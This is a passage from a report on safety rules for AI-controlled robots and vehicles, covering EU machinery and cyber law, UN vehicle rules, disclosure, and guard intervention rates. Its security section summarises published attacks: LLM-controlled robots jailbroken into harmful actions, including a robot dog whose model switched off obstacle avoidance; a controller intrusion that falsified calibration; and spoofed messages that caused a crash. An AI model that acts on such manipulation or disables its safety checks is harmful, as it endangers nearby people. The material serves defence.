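Makers often show that they meet EU law by following a standard the EU has officially listed. IBF Solutions reports that the EU listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 on 7 September 2026, but under the old Directive. The European annex in BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) also compares the standard only with the Directive. A certificate based on that listing does not by itself show that a robot meets the new Regulation's added requirements.

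One of those requirements is that connecting another device to a machine, physically or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. This matters directly for AI planners because a computer that runs a VLA model and sends commands to an arm is such a device.

Several industry groups asked the European Commission to delay the cybersecurity provisions. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), CECIMO, the association of European machine-tool makers, and its partners say members worry that authorities may interpret the requirements differently because other new laws overlap with them. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that the groups estimated costs of over €1 million per platform design and proposed a start date of 11 December 2027.

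The European Trade Union Confederation opposed an earlier version of the request for a delay, which also covered AI. It argued that makers had known about the dangers of remote access for years, and that more time would not make unwilling companies prepare. The consolidated law of 29 May 2026 contains no such delay. A separate proposal on digital paperwork and common technical specifications had reached the committee stage by February 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications* (2026).

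An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies workplace risks. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the detailed requirements.

These requirements concern AI that performs a safety function, such as a vision system that detects people. A fixed speed limit is not an AI system, even if the commands it checks come from a neural network. A learned check is harder to classify. The Machinery Regulation has special assessment procedures for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Industry groups have complained that this term is unclear, and its meaning could matter a great deal for a neural network that stops learning after installation.

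### What vehicle makers have to provide

The Machinery Regulation does not apply to ordinary road vehicles, which have their own rules. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The original 2020 version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised this to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes.

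The original version contains limits that engineers can test. At 60 km/h, the car must normally stay 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, or about 27 m. With the assumptions from the earlier example, the RSS formula gives about 30 m at that speed. For a vehicle that cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

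where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. At a difference of 10 m/s, this is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 m. The formula allows 0.35 s to react and assumes braking of 6 m/s², so a car with weaker brakes or a slower check could not meet the requirement.

Regulation No. 157 also requires the car to record events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre. These records could help an investigator, but they would not show every small correction a motion check makes to a planned path.

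IEEE 2846, a voluntary standard from 2022, lists the assumptions that a safety model such as RSS should include about other road users, including their speeds, accelerations and reaction times. It does not prescribe the values, so two companies can both follow it and leave very different gaps. A deployer should ask for the values used in the check, such as the top speed assumed for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

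The UN's forum for vehicle rules also planned a vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft would require monitoring of vehicles in use and a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. UN rules bind only the countries that apply them. The United States does not apply Regulation No. 157, and makers there certify their own vehicles under federal standards. A company that operates in several countries may therefore need different documents for the same car.

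### What deployers can learn from security research

Published attacks can reveal assumptions that a handbook leaves out. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) found in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* that an intruder who broke into an industrial arm's controller could change the arm's calibration and falsify the state shown to the operator. They notified ABB, the maker.

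An incorrect calibration causes the same kind of error in the check as a faulty joint sensor. If the calibration of an arm's base joint is off by 2 degrees, a hand 1 metre away is about 3.5 cm from where the controller calculates it to be. A deployer can leave a larger margin, and can also test the calibration by having the arm touch a fixed mark at the start of each shift or by measuring the arm's position with an independent sensor.

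Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, showed that people could manipulate three systems controlled by language models into harmful actions. On one commercial robot dog, the model could switch off obstacle avoidance. Deployers should therefore give the planner no command that disables the check or changes its limits.

The signals the check receives also need protection. In a simulated contest that Li and colleagues describe, an attacking program sent messages on a channel a backup driver was watching. The backup stood down and the car crashed. The deployer can reduce this risk by running the check on a separate computer and accepting messages only from verified senders.

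Another weakness is that a program could alter a command after the check has approved it but before it is executed. Li and colleagues also describe a physics laboratory where each approval is a digital token tied to the exact contents of the command, so the token stops working if the command changes. For an arm, placing the check before the controller, with no other program in between, may achieve the same result more simply.

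#### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network, including many robots. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting and any severe security incident that affects their product. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notice for an incident.

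The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk. A deployer should therefore make sure the maker has a current contact for every site, and decide in advance who may stop the robots when a warning arrives.

The 24-hour reporting duty does not apply to a flaw that a researcher has found but nobody has exploited, or to an injury without a security cause. The Act's other main requirements, including those on handling vulnerabilities, apply from 11 December 2027. The Act does not cover ordinary cars, which have separate UN cybersecurity rules.

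#### Does disclosure help attackers?

Publishing an attack can help people who want to repeat it. For example, an attacker who reads that a check ignores the elbow learns which part of the arm to use. This is a greater concern for robots than for most software, because a successful attack can injure someone and a factory may wait for a planned shutdown to install updates.

Robey and colleagues acknowledged that their findings could enable physical harm. They gave a draft to the makers of all three systems and to leading AI companies before publishing. They argued that these systems could not yet cause catastrophic harm, that attacks on two of them required physical access, and that defences are needed before robots become more capable. They also noted that published attacks on chatbots had helped researchers build stronger defences.

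The argument about physical access is weaker for a robot in a shop or hospital, where many strangers can approach it. But if the flaw stayed secret, deployers would have no reason to change their settings and would remain exposed to anyone who found it independently.

Notifying makers first and delaying the details an attacker would need avoids most of this conflict. A deployer can act on a warning without a working attack, as long as they know which versions have the flaw, what could happen, which limit or connection to change, and how to test the change. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly lets makers, in justified cases, delay publishing details of a fixed flaw until users have had a chance to install the update. The delay needs an end date, since a maker could otherwise postpone an expensive repair indefinitely.

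Speed limits, stopping distances, sensor errors and test conditions can be published without delay. Knowing a speed limit does not help an attacker exceed it if the check works, and withholding these facts mainly harms deployers.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure leads researchers to develop defences. Robey and colleagues called for physical safety filters, and several of them helped develop RoboGuard the following year. Tests in the later benchmark, which used Robey and colleagues' published attack, showed that RoboGuard was weaker than its own tests had suggested. Neither their study nor the one by Quarta and colleagues shows that disclosure led deployers to add motion checks, because neither followed deployers after publication. To show this, a study would need to compare sites' settings before and after a warning, ideally alongside those of similar sites that did not receive it.

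### Why results should include the intervention rate

Li and colleagues argue that a result with a guard running reflects both the model and the guard, so the report should state how often the guard intervened. In the drone trials, for example, no aircraft left its zone, but only because the server blocked 62 orders from the models.

Suppose two planners each complete 1,000 hours without an accident. The check blocked 2 dangerous commands from one planner and 400 from the other. If the check catches 99% of dangerous commands, the expected number it missed is

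$$N_{\text{missed}} = N_{\text{blocked}} \times \frac{1 - 0.99}{0.99},$$

which is about 0.02 for one planner and 4 for the other. Those 4 may have caused no accident because nobody was nearby. The accident counts are identical, but a deployer with a crowded site has good reason to prefer the planner with 2.

An intervention rate is useful only if its unit is clear. If a filter runs 100 times a second and holds an arm back for 2 seconds, the developer could count one intervention or 200. Deployers could compare systems if developers reported both continuous events and changed commands, per hour and per task. Developers should also separate blocked commands from altered ones and give a count for each rule, because frequent corrections at the edge of the box need a different fix from frequent stops near people.

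A count of interventions does not separate dangerous commands from harmless ones, so someone also has to review a random sample of both the interventions and the commands that passed. If 90 of 100 sampled interventions were unnecessary, the deployer should look for a faulty sensor or an overcautious setting before blaming the planner. Otherwise, workers who see a robot stop for no reason several times an hour may switch the check off.
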